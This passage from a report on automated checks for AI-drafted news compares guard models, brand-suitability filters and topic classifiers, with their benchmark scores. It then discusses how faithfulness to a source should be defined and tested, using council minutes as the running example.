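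Qwen3Guard also reports whether a response is a refusal. A guard model will normally pass "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" because it is a safe answer in a chat, but publishing it as a newspaper article would be embarrassing. A publisher can easily use the refusal label to block such responses.

Besides harmful content, IBM's Granite Guardian can check whether the retrieved documents support an answer. It calls this groundedness, which is close to what this report calls faithfulness. It also checks whether the documents are relevant to the question and whether the answer addresses it. Given the minutes as a source, it could in principle catch a wrong vote count, which falls under none of Llama Guard's 14 categories. Wróbel and colleagues cite a result of 0.854 on groundedness benchmarks, meaning that the model ranks a randomly chosen unsupported answer as riskier than a supported one about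 85% of the time.

Newer versions of Granite Guardian also accept a rule in the user's own words. Version 4.1 takes a criterion and returns yes or no, with or without written reasoning, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

GLiGuard is a much smaller model, with 0.3 billion parameters. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard read from left to right and write their answers one token at a time. GLiGuard is an encoder, a type of model that reads the whole text at once and scores labels directly. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) place the label names in front of the text so that a single pass scores them all. On one graphics processor, GLiGuard took 32 milliseconds to check a text of 256 tokens, enough for the housing item, while the largest Qwen3Guard took 428. For 10,000 drafts in a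 row, that is about five minutes against 71. The difference would be decisive in a busy chat service, but a publisher with no reader waiting could use either.

A small model that takes labels as part of its input may still handle new labels poorly. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) tested related encoders on a task unrelated to safety, sorting bank customers' questions by intent. Two compact versions specialised for safety were right 8% and 1% of the time, while a version designed for wider use was right 59% of the time. GLiGuard's developers list tests with other moderation policies as future work.

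OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, the developer supplies a policy with each request, and the model writes out its reasoning about the policy before it gives a label. An editor can read the reasoning to find out which rule the draft seems to break. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including wording that does not reflect the policy supplied. The model is also slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which content its internal version should examine.

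The wording of the policy matters a good deal for a model like this. When Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-safeguard, it wrote a policy that exempts sensitive topics raised for news, education or fiction. Without such an exemption, the model could block a news publisher's crime reports.

Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a 4-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA released in June 2026, combines the two approaches. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a standard mode that uses a built-in taxonomy and returns short labels, and a custom mode that applies the user's own policy and can write brief reasoning before its answer. A publisher could run every draft through the standard mode and use the slower custom mode only for its house rules.

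### Scores on standard tests

The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for judging responses. Higher is better, and a dash means that the named source gives no score.

| Guard model | Source | XSTest | HarmBench | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Qwen Team | 89.8 | 84.5 | 67.9 | 45.2 | 66.1 | 69.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Qwen Team | 88.9 | 83.3 | 68.6 | 42.5 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
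| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | Qwen Team | 92.1 | 87.2 | 86.6 | 70.5 | 86.1 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | Qwen Team | 93.7 | 86.5 | 85.5 | 64.2 | 86.4 | 77.3 |
| GLiGuard (0.3B) | Zaratiana and colleagues | 74.3 | 91.0 | 81.1 | 84.5 | – | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 (4B) | NVIDIA | 87 | – | – | – | 85 | 77 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Granite Guardian is missing because its groundedness result uses a different measure. All six tests use replies to chat prompts, so none measures how well a guard model handles news items.

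*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which presents another family of guard models, sensibly limits comparisons of published scores to those with a compatible task, portion of the data, positive class and definition of F1. The first four rows come closest to meeting this condition because one team produced them, although that team was testing its own product against competitors.

GLiGuard's row is harder to interpret. Zaratiana and colleagues report macro-averaged F1, the average of one score for finding unsafe texts and another for recognising safe ones. Their figures for the competing models are identical to the Qwen Team's, which the Qwen Team labels only as F1. If the Qwen Team counted only unsafe texts, GLiGuard's 14-point lead on SafeRLHF may partly reflect the difference in metrics. NVIDIA states that Nemotron's scores are for the harmful class, but the model has an advantage on Aegis 2.0 because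 the two share a taxonomy.

The Qwen Team's headline averages can mislead because they use the better of the two modes on each test, a choice users can't make in advance. This makes little difference for responses, where the 8-billion-parameter model averages 83.9% that way and 83.6% in strict mode throughout. For prompts, the average falls from 90.0% to about 86% when either mode is used throughout, slightly below the 87.0% of a rival, PolyGuard.

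The same model can score very differently even in one company's own tests. Meta reported an F1 of 93.9% for Llama Guard 3 on its in-house test of English responses. In a later in-house test, Llama Guard 3 scored only about 53%, eight points below Llama Guard 4's 61%. The later test gave 13 categories equal weight, so rare and difficult ones counted as much as common ones, which may explain part of the drop. Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the unsafe English responses in that test and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones.

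In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 guard models on the same 79,331 prompts. Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, catching 84% of the unsafe prompts. Llama Guard 4 caught only 33% and gpt-oss-safeguard 25%, and the researchers call models with such low recall dangerously conservative.

That judgement depends on the labels. About 85% of the prompts, including every safe one, come from RealToxicityPrompts, where a prompt counts as unsafe if any of seven Perspective scores exceeds 0.5. The benchmark therefore largely measures how closely each guard model agrees with Perspective. Llama Guard 4 flagged 81% of the prompts about violence and 82% of those about suicide and self-harm, but only 19% of the harassment prompts and 12% of the profanity prompts, categories that its policy mostly or entirely leaves out.

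The ranking also depends on how the testers counted Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial". Harsh and colleagues counted controversial prompts as unsafe. Counting them as safe would have cut Qwen3Guard's recall from 84% to 47% and moved it from first place to tenth, while raising its precision from 69% to 89%. They argue that a third label doesn't help a system that must either block or allow. That is a fair point about chat, but a publisher with editors can send them the uncertain cases.

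### Dedicated guards against general models

A publisher may be able to use a large general model instead of a dedicated guard model, since both can read a policy. On Meta's in-house test, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 93.9%, while GPT-4, given the same MLCommons categories, had 80.5%. But Meta had trained Llama Guard 3 for exactly this policy.

By October 2025 the gap had nearly closed. OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model labelled the text correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, and OpenAI's general model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. The general model that OpenAI had turned into the guard scored only 32.5%, so the extra training clearly helped a fairly small model match a stronger one. On ToxicChat, gpt-5-thinking was slightly ahead, with an F1 of 81.0% against the guard's 79.3%. OpenAI adds that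 a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat a guard that reasons directly from the policy.

Large general models scored highest in the broadest recent comparison. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general models and eight dedicated guards on text, images, audio and video, using the same ten risk categories. The overall score combines how well a model catches harmful requests, leaves harmless ones alone and ignores superficial cues. The general models MiMo-V2.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came first and second, with 91.9 and 87.6 out of 100. The best existing guard, OmniGuard-7B, scored 86.0.

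Those totals are of limited use to a publisher of text. Half the material consists of jailbreaks, many hidden in pictures or sound, and the benchmark tests users' requests, not the answers. The guards tested were also built for several media, so Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and the other guards that specialize in text were not included.

Averaged over the five ordinary text sets alone, MiMo-V2.5 has an F1 of 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 86%, OmniGuard-7B 84%, and the general model from which OmniGuard-7B was made 83%. With differences this small, size may matter more than specialisation, and MiMo-V2.5 has over 40 times as many parameters as OmniGuard-7B.

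Wang and colleagues also trained a guard from Qwen3-Omni-30B, a general model. Training raised its score against jailbreaks from 67.7 to 88.9, but its average F1 on the five text sets rose only from 86% to 87%. It also wrongly flagged 14% of a set of harmless text questions, up from 4%. The operator of a public chatbot might accept that tradeoff, but a publisher whose own staff write the prompts benefits less from the improvement against jailbreaks and still has to deal with the extra false alarms.

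Specialised training may make a model worse at following somebody else's rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Llama Guard on posts from the social network Bluesky. Replacing its built-in categories with Bluesky's policy improved its results, but it still did worse than the general model it is built on for all four groups of posts. In *SafePro* (2026), which tests AI agents doing professional work, gpt-oss-safeguard recognised 50.5% of unsafe instructions and Qwen3Guard recognised 10.9%. General models prompted to act as judges did much better.

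Small general models, however, may need guard training to be usable as safety classifiers. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested dedicated guards and general models on the same items. The dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms, although several missed more breaches outside the categories they were designed for. Llama 3.1 8B, the general model on which Meta built Llama Guard 3, flagged 85% of the harmless items when Hu simply asked it to moderate them.

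For the regional publisher, a large general model that reads the house rules is probably the better detector, but it costs more per draft. A downloadable guard, however, doesn't change without notice and keeps unpublished drafts on the publisher's own computers. It also gives the probability behind each label, which some hosted models don't provide. Hu could get only a verdict and a self-reported confidence from OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, which gives a publisher a much cruder scale for setting a threshold.

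## Banned topics and brand rules

A draft can be harmless under every safety category and still break its publisher's own rules. None of Llama Guard's 14 categories covers praise for a rival newspaper, an endorsement of a council candidate, a joke beside a report of a fatal crash, or a product claim that the company's lawyers have not approved. Other publishers might allow any of these, so each publisher has to write its own rules as well as enforce them.

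### Brand safety and brand suitability

Advertisers divide such rules into brand safety and brand suitability. Brand safety covers material that no reputable company wants near its name, such as terrorist propaganda. Brand suitability covers material that some companies accept and others avoid, such as a betting column, which may suit a sports site but not a children's magazine. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertising industry group that closed in 2024, set a "floor" of content that no advertising should support and graded the risk of everything above it, so that each advertiser could choose how much risk to accept.

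A publisher can take most of its brand safety rules from a ready-made guard model, but suitability rules depend on who is publishing. For *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024), specialists wrote content policies for five fictional organisations. A games company allows graphic fights but no severed limbs. A book publisher serving Arab and Islamic regions bans content featuring alcoholic drinks, so a story about a character who opens a bar breaks its policy, though few other publishers would object.

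### What word lists cost the news

The simplest way to enforce either kind of rule is a list of forbidden words. Amazon's guardrail layer includes one, which matches words or phrases exactly, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*. Advertisers have long used similar lists to keep their ads away from certain stories. If "attack" is on the list, the software withholds the ad from any page containing the word, whether the page is about a bombing, a heart attack or a football match.

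In 2019 Cheq, a company that sells an alternative to word lists, tested a typical list on stories from major news sites and found that it blocked 57% of the neutral or positive ones. Cheq and an economist at the University of Baltimore estimated that such lists cost American news publishers $2.8 billion that year. Early in the pandemic many advertisers added "coronavirus" to their lists. Newsworks, the marketing body for Britain's national newspapers, estimated in April 2020 that this would cost its members £50 million over three months.

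Cheq and Newsworks both had reasons to prefer large numbers, and some of the money probably moved to other news pages. But the cause is clear enough, since reporters routinely use the blocked words to cover war, illness and crime. A publisher that runs such a list over its own drafts loses the article as well as the advertisement beside it.

Word lists work well for names. The name of a rival's subscription service can be written in a limited number of ways, and an editor can see at once why the list blocked a draft.

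### One rule, four methods

The regional publisher might want a rule against investment advice, because local companies praise their own shares in press releases and a model could turn that praise into a recommendation. Three sentences about an invented company show how hard the rule is to enforce:

- **Clear breach:** "Buy shares in Tarnside Foods before Friday's results."
- **Near miss:** "The council's pension fund voted not to buy shares in Tarnside Foods."
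- **Paraphrase:** "Anyone with spare savings should get into Tarnside Foods while it is cheap."

If the word list contains "buy shares" and "invest", its results are certain. The other rows in the table give the likely results.

| Method | Clear breach | Near miss | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Catches it | Wrongly flags it | Misses it |
| Similarity to example sentences | Catches it | Probably flags it wrongly | May catch it, depending on the threshold |
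| Trained topic classifier | Catches it | Passes it if the training data included similar reports | Probably catches it |
| Model that reads the rule | Catches it | Passes it if the rule exempts reports | Probably catches it |

The second method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software compares the draft's embedding with those of a few example breaches, usually by cosine similarity, which treats the lists as vectors and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. This can catch a paraphrase that shares no words with the examples. But embeddings mostly reflect what a sentence is about, so this method can also flag the sentence about the pension fund's vote, because it is about buying shares, as the advice is.

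A classifier trained on labelled sentences, some that break the rule and some that don't, can learn to distinguish advising from reporting. The fourth method is to give a general model or a guard model the rule in plain language and ask whether the draft breaks it.

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, compared versions of the last three methods on 17,201 synthetic requests to chatbots, some of them off topic. Comparing each request with six examples gave 94% precision but only 63% recall. The best trained classifier reached 99% on both. GPT-4o mini, given instructions but no training for the task, reached 95% precision and 99% recall.

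The classifier's F1 of 99% is inflated because the same language model wrote its training and test examples. Chua and colleagues also tested it on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful and harmless requests, where its F1 was 72%. JailbreakBench tests for harmful requests rather than off-topic ones, so the lower score doesn't show how well the classifier would handle real off-topic requests.

*Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on financial advice. The researchers tested guardrails on requests that a compliance officer and trained annotators had labelled using a written ban. OpenAI's moderation service, which has no category for financial advice, had an F1 score of 9%. Llama Guard 3, with the ban written into its prompt, scored 67%. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit,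 set up with example phrases, scored 74%, and GPT-4o, given the policy to read, scored 80%. The researchers' own small classifiers scored between 86% and 91%.

O'Neill and colleagues work for Dynamo AI, which sells guardrails, and they tested users' requests rather than finished articles. Their ranking is still plausible, and it supports using trained classifiers for rules that rarely change. But, as OpenAI points out, a publisher needs many labelled examples to train a classifier and must retrain it whenever the policy changes.

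Synthetic data reduces that cost. Dynamo AI had a language model generate up to 5,000 training examples for each policy from that policy's lists of allowed and disallowed behaviour. *Fence* (2026) uses a similar method for topic limits and reports that small models trained this way outperform a large model given simple prompts. The publisher still has to write a clear rule first, because any confusion in the rule will carry over to the generated examples.

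### Denied topics in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon sells a ready-made topic filter in Bedrock, its service for running AI models. The customer gives each banned topic a name, a definition of up to 200 characters and, optionally, up to five sample phrases (AWS, *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*). One guardrail can hold up to 30 topics (AWS, *GuardrailTopicPolicy*).

AWS uses investment advice as its example, defining it as "inquiries, guidance, or recommendations" about managing money or assets for a return. That definition suits a bank's chatbot, which should turn such questions away, but it would cause trouble for a newspaper because it also covers an accurate report that an adviser told the council's pension committee to sell its tobacco shares. AWS's wording takes up 194 of the 200 characters allowed, which leaves no room for an exception. A publisher would need a shorter definition,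 such as "Telling readers to buy, sell or keep an investment. Reports of what others did or were advised to do are allowed."

### Training models to stay on topic

Few public datasets cover banned topics. One of the best known is CantTalkAboutThis (Sreedhar, Rebedea et al., 2024), which NVIDIA built to train chatbots to stay on topic. A language model invented 60 scenarios in each of nine fields, such as banking and travel, and wrote detailed chatbot instructions for each scenario. It then wrote two conversations per scenario, 1,080 in total, and five "distractors" for each conversation. A distractor is a user message that tries to lead the chatbot off topic, such as a question about how to get a pilot's licence after the chatbot has confirmed a flight.

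General models handled off-topic distractors badly. GPT-4 Turbo deflected 74% of the distractors that GPT-4 had written, and only 53% of those that two experts wrote for 20 banking conversations. After training on the GPT-4 data, NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 99% on GPT-4's distractors and 84% on the experts'. The experts' distractors were harder because they stayed closer to the conversation. In a flight booking, for example, a question about beaches near the destination is harder to recognize as off-topic than a request for a book recommendation.

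A publisher should expect the same difference. A draft about the council's pension fund may end with a sentence on what the fund's success means for readers' own savings, though it won't suddenly turn to stock tips.

Despite the dataset's name, only about 2% of the rules in its instructions forbid a subject, and more than half concern the order of the conversation. Publishers may find it most useful as training data for guard models. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) added it to the training data for a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The model's average F1 on unfamiliar policies rose from 87.1% to 89.3%.

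### Guard models for house rules

DynaGuard, from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, is a guard model trained specifically on rules of this kind. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025, *DynaGuard*) wrote about 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000. Typical rules are "Do not give discounts" and "Avoid references to warfare". The team combined the rules into 40,000 policies and generated a conversation for each.

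On a separate test of 543 conversations, the 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard had an F1 of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o mini and 13.1% for Llama Guard 3. The researchers had put all the rules into one custom Llama Guard category called "Policy Violations", which was very different from the hazards it was trained on. Some breaches also emerged only over several turns of conversation, whereas a news item is a single text. Llama Guard's low score is still good evidence against pasting a style guide into an ordinary safety classifier.

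DynaGuard can also explain which rule a text breaks. When Hoover and colleagues passed these explanations to a small model that had failed to follow instructions, its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Feedback from Llama Guard 3 did not help.

Even a correct verdict doesn't prove that a model applied the rule. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took texts that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy and had models judge the texts again, so that the right answer became "safe". DynaGuard switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Reordering the rules also cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing guard model, but any publisher can repeat their simple test. If the regional publisher dropped its ban on investment advice, a guard like DynaGuard might keep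 blocking the same drafts.

A partial remedy is to check one rule at a time. Hoover and colleagues did this when they labelled their training data, because general models perform best when checking a single rule. Checking a draft against 20 rules this way takes 20 runs.

### Nemotron 3.5 with and without reasoning

NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety on two sets of custom policies. Dynaguardrail, which comes from Dynamo AI and is unrelated to DynaGuard, covers general safety, financial advice, tax advice and prompt injection. COSA consists of the five policies by Zhang and colleagues, each with 40 test prompts. Some prompts ask for allowed content, some for forbidden content and some for both. NVIDIA doesn't name the measure for these scores, but it used F1 for the model's predecessor.

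| Test set | Policy | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynaguardrail | General safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Dynaguardrail | Financial advice | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Dynaguardrail | Tax advice | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Dynaguardrail | Prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| COSA | Game development | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| COSA | Public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| COSA | Book publisher, Arab and Islamic regions | 0.81 | 0.82 |
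| COSA | Language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| COSA | Film production | 0.86 | 0.73 |

Reasoning lowered the scores for general safety, prompt injection and film production. The first two drops fit earlier results in *Safety Through Reasoning*, where a model trained to reason also did slightly worse on those policies than one trained to answer directly. Both policies resemble what guard models learn in ordinary safety training, so reasoning may add little.

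The fall for film production is larger but less reliable. If half of the 40 prompts were breaches, five verdicts changing from right to wrong would be enough to cause it. In the earlier study, reasoning raised the film score. The 11-point gain for game development was also measured on only 40 prompts. Reasoning changed the average score on each test set by less than one point. A publisher can't tell from these figures which mode will suit its own rule, and would do better to try both on a few hundred of its own drafts.

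### How to write a rule that can be tested

NVIDIA's sample policy for Nemotron 3.5 forbids "Glorifying or trivializing suffering, death, and tragic events". Two editors could easily disagree about whether a light-hearted obituary trivialises death, and then nobody can say whether the guard model judged it correctly. A rule such as "An item that reports a death must not contain a pun or an exclamation mark" covers less, but people can check whether an item breaks it. Catching a joke in the next item on the page requires a separate check that receives both items.

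O'Neill and colleagues describe each policy by its name, a short description, allowed and disallowed behaviour and, optionally, examples. The regional publisher could set out its investment rule in a similar way:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Rule | An item must not advise readers to buy, sell or keep an investment |
| Scope | Headlines, captions and text, including quotations addressed to readers; shares, bonds, funds and cryptocurrency |
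| Exceptions | Reports of what somebody bought or sold; advice to a council or company, if the item names who gave it; warnings about fraud |
| Breaches | "Anyone with spare savings should get into Tarnside Foods while it is cheap." "Readers with tobacco shares should follow the council and sell." |
| Allowed | "The council's pension fund voted not to buy shares in Tarnside Foods." "Hymans, the fund's adviser, told councillors to sell its tobacco shares." |

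The two sentences about tobacco shares are the most useful examples because they have the same subject and much of the same vocabulary, but differ in who receives the advice, which is what the rule is about.

The publisher should check that people can apply the rule before using it. Hoover and colleagues had people check 40 examples at a time, then removed ambiguous policies and improved the labelling instructions. They repeated this four times, until people agreed with at least 90% of the labels. Two editors could label 40 drafts separately and rewrite the rule wherever they disagree. The publisher can then test the guard model on the labelled drafts, as long as none of them appears as an example in the rule. To see whether the model was using the rule, the publisher can delete it and rerun the drafts that break it, as Li and colleagues did.

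### When a rule suppresses a legitimate subject

Even a well-tested rule can block coverage of legitimate subjects. A ban on party politics, for example, would remove much of the point of reporting on a council. This harm is harder to detect than lost advertising, which shows up in the accounts, because readers cannot notice an article that never appeared. Sreedhar and colleagues acknowledge in *CantTalkAboutThis* that the same training could restrict models to certain topics or impose biases.

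Defenders of such rules can reply that every publisher chooses what to cover, and that a written rule is easier to challenge than an editor's unspoken habit. A rule can also forbid an act without banning the subject, as "Do not endorse a party or candidate" still allows full coverage of an election. Hoover and colleagues give similar examples, such as a medical service that blocks sexual content but allows discussion of anatomy, and a system that may discuss violence in the news but not help plan it.

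This is a good answer to clumsy rules, but not to deliberate ones. A rule such as "Do not criticise the developer that sponsors our sports pages" is precise and easy to test, and a guard model could enforce it on 10,000 drafts a day. Better classifiers would make it more effective. Staff and readers can object to the rule only if the publisher lets them see the policy.

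## What it means for a text to be faithful to its source

An item can follow every house rule and still report the wrong vote. To catch that error, a publisher has to compare the draft with the minutes and needs a standard for what counts as a match. The usual standard is faithfulness, which means that the source supports every claim in the text.

Support here means that the source entails the claim, so if the source is true, the claim must be true too. The wording can differ. If the minutes record "Resolved: that permission be granted (7–4)", "Councillors backed the plan by seven votes to four" is faithful. Sharing words with the source does not make a claim faithful. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives the example of a statement that an account exceeded its limit when it was below it. The statement is wrong even if it contains the right names and numbers.

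Faithfulness is judged claim by claim. "After a heated debate, the committee approved 40 homes on Mill Lane by seven votes to four" contains five claims, about the debate, the decision, the number of homes, the site and the vote. If the minutes don't mention a heated debate, the sentence is unfaithful. Some evaluators instead report the share of claims that are supported, which here is 80%. That share is useful for comparing models, but a publisher deciding about one item probably wants every claim to be supported, since one invented claim is enough to require a correction.

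Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material that isn't in the source. The sample data in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for descriptions of places, list 79 restaurants and don't mention transport. A description based on these data would contain an intrinsic hallucination if it gave a different number of restaurants, and an extrinsic one if it gave a number of stations.

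### Truth, citation and completeness

A text is factual if it is true of the world, whatever its source says. Minutes that correctly record a vote but name Councillor Shah as the proposer, when it was Councillor Shaw, contain a factual error.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The minutes support it** | "The committee approved the scheme by seven votes to four." | "Councillor Shah proposed the motion." |
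| **The minutes do not support it** | "The site was a brickworks until 1974." | "The vote was unanimous." |

A perfect faithfulness check passes everything in the top row, and a perfect fact-check passes everything in the left column. If the model happened to correct the name to Shaw, the faithfulness check would stop the draft even though it was true.

Journalists often write true sentences that a strict faithfulness check would reject. Maynez and colleagues asked people to compare one-sentence summaries with 500 BBC articles. Models wrote some of the summaries, and the others were the journalists' own opening sentences, which the researchers had removed from the articles. In 77% of those openings, all three annotators marked something the remaining text did not support. The researchers presumed that the journalists' additions were true. Over 90% of the models' additions were wrong, though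 those models were much weaker than today's.

Whether a text cites its sources correctly is a separate question from whether it is faithful to them. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, calls an answer "misgrounded" if it misinterprets a source it cites or cites one that does not apply. For example, a tool might retrieve a case from the wrong jurisdiction and summarise it accurately. The answer would be grounded by the usual definition in computer science, but a lawyer couldn't use it. Similarly, a link to the minutes shows readers where to look, but the item may still disagree with the minutes, and an item with no links can be faithful.

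A text can also be faithful to its source while leaving out much of it. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) had language models explain decisions in Formula 1 races, such as when a driver changed tyres. The race data supplied a complete list of the relevant facts, so Santillana could measure both how many of a model's claims were supported and how many of the relevant facts it included. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest share of supported claims, 89%, but included only 46% of the relevant facts. It ranked last of six general models on the harmonic mean of the two scores. Portuguese was the extreme case. In both English and Spanish, the model with the highest share of supported claims ranked second on the harmonic mean.

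Telling the models to state every fact they could support did not solve the problem. Across five models, the average share of relevant facts fell from 60% to 47%.

### Hard cases

The most disputed case in the table is the brickworks, a true detail that came from the model's own knowledge. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, so the brickworks detail makes its sentence unfaithful. The scoring rules in *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing question-answering tools, count common knowledge as supported. Maynez and colleagues also favour allowing background knowledge, because a good sports report draws on an understanding of the game. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise states that true additions could improve summaries.

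Background detail can improve an article, but a checker that has only the meeting minutes cannot verify whether a detail such as a brickworks or a tannery is real or invented. A publisher that wants such background can add a local history file to the sources. Details found in that file then count as supported, and the definition of faithfulness stays the same.

A figure that needs arithmetic is easier to judge. If 12 of the 40 homes will be affordable according to the minutes, "30% of the homes" is faithful, even though the minutes don't give a percentage. The rules in *RankJudge* (2026) likewise accept reasonable inferences from several statements. "Almost a third" is less clear, and *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends that developers define numerical tolerances for such cases. Publishers should also test a checker on their own calculations, because benchmarks may not cover arithmetic.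 The prompts in the FACTS Grounding benchmark, for instance, avoid mathematical reasoning, according to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025).

A summary can be faithful to its source and still be false, because the source itself may be false. Suppose Tarnside Foods announces in a press release that new ovens have halved its gas use, and they haven't. The summary "New ovens have halved gas use at Tarnside Foods" passes a faithfulness check even though it is false. "Tarnside Foods says new ovens have halved its gas use" also passes, and is true because the company did say it. The check cannot detect the company's lie in either version, but the second at least shows readers whose claim it is.

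Dropping an attribution can change a claim. A newspaper report that reads "Police said the man started the fire" supports only the claim that police said so, so "The man started the fire" is unfaithful to that report. The same sentence would be faithful to a police press release that states outright that the man did it. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) lists the loss of important qualifications among the things that make a summary hard to judge. For accusations as serious as arson, a publisher would be wise to add a separate rule that allegations keep their attribution, whichever document the model worked from.

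A summary can also be misleading even if each of its sentences is faithful to the source. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people examine 1,600 summaries made entirely of text copied from news articles, and 30% had at least one problem. One summary of a story about removing rubbish from Everest put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", as if they had died collecting litter. Most of the problems were milder, such as a "he" or a "but" with nothing to refer back to. About 5% of the summaries misled readers in other ways, including through a biased selection of text.

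True statements can also mislead because of their order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) describes a story in which Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and she then goes out with John. If a retelling puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence. Checkers that look at one claim at a time could barely tell such reordered stories from honest ones. The definition covers this case if the implied cause counts as a claim, because the source doesn't support it.

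The definition does not easily cover omission. "Nineteen residents wrote in support of the scheme" is faithful even if the minutes also record 240 objections. To prevent this, the publisher needs a completeness rule, such as requiring any item that reports support to report opposition too. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews, found that missing background was the main reason factual previews misled, and that adding a little of it was often enough to fix them. But if the minutes leave out the objections, comparing the item with the minutes will not reveal the omission. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) addresses this problem by comparing several articles about the same event.

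A text can be faithful to its source and still say almost nothing useful, as in "The planning committee met on Tuesday and discussed several matters." A text with no claims at all is faithful by definition. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore recommends reporting that there was nothing to check instead of awarding a perfect score. Maynez and colleagues point out that anyone can pass an entailment test by copying the first sentence of the source. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) disqualifies answers that are too vague to meet the request.

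Prompts that warn against invention can push a model in this direction. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, hid facts in condensed novels by Balzac and quizzed four models on them. When the prompt also told ChatGPT-5-mini to say it didn't know when the answer was not in the text, its score for avoiding fabrication rose from 74% to 90%. But its accuracy on facts stated explicitly in the text fell from 96% to 90%, and with the longest texts from 89% to 72%. The other three models lost little or no accuracy overall. A publisher that uses such a prompt should also require minimum content, such as the decision, the vote and the address.

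### The labelling problem

Researchers who test hallucination detectors need to know which answers in the test are hallucinations. They often have software label the answers by comparing each with a short reference answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, show that this can confuse two criteria. With R for the reference and c for a claim in the answer, an answer counts as a hallucination in these cases:

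- **Reference faithfulness:** for some c, R ⊭ c, meaning that the reference does not support the claim.
- **Factual correctness:** for some c, R ⊨ ¬c, meaning that the reference contradicts the claim, or c is a specific, checkable detail that is false.

The criteria give different results when a correct answer includes an extra true fact. In one example, the question was which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference was "Melbourne". An answer adding that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria was a hallucination by the first criterion but correct by the second.

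Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three public datasets and had three small models answer each, which gave 900 answers. One person labelled all the answers for factual correctness, looking things up when the reference was too short to decide. A second person labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 90%. Seven language models then judged the same answers under different instructions.

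With faithfulness instructions, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human had accepted. With instructions that allowed true additions, it flagged 40. Claude Opus 4.7's count only fell from 28 to 24, so judges can apply the same instruction very differently. The researchers also tested whether the second prompt worked better only because it was longer and more structured. GPT-5-mini's false-positive rates were 53% and 64% with the two faithfulness prompts, and 12% and 11% with the two factual ones, so the change in criterion explained the drop.

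A further experiment tested whether the extra details were to blame. Another model cut 140 answers that both people had accepted down to the core answer, without adding or changing a word. People checked the cuts and rejected two, leaving 138 pairs, and the average length fell from 48 words to 16. Using the faithfulness instructions, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). The extra details therefore account for much of the problem, but not all of it.

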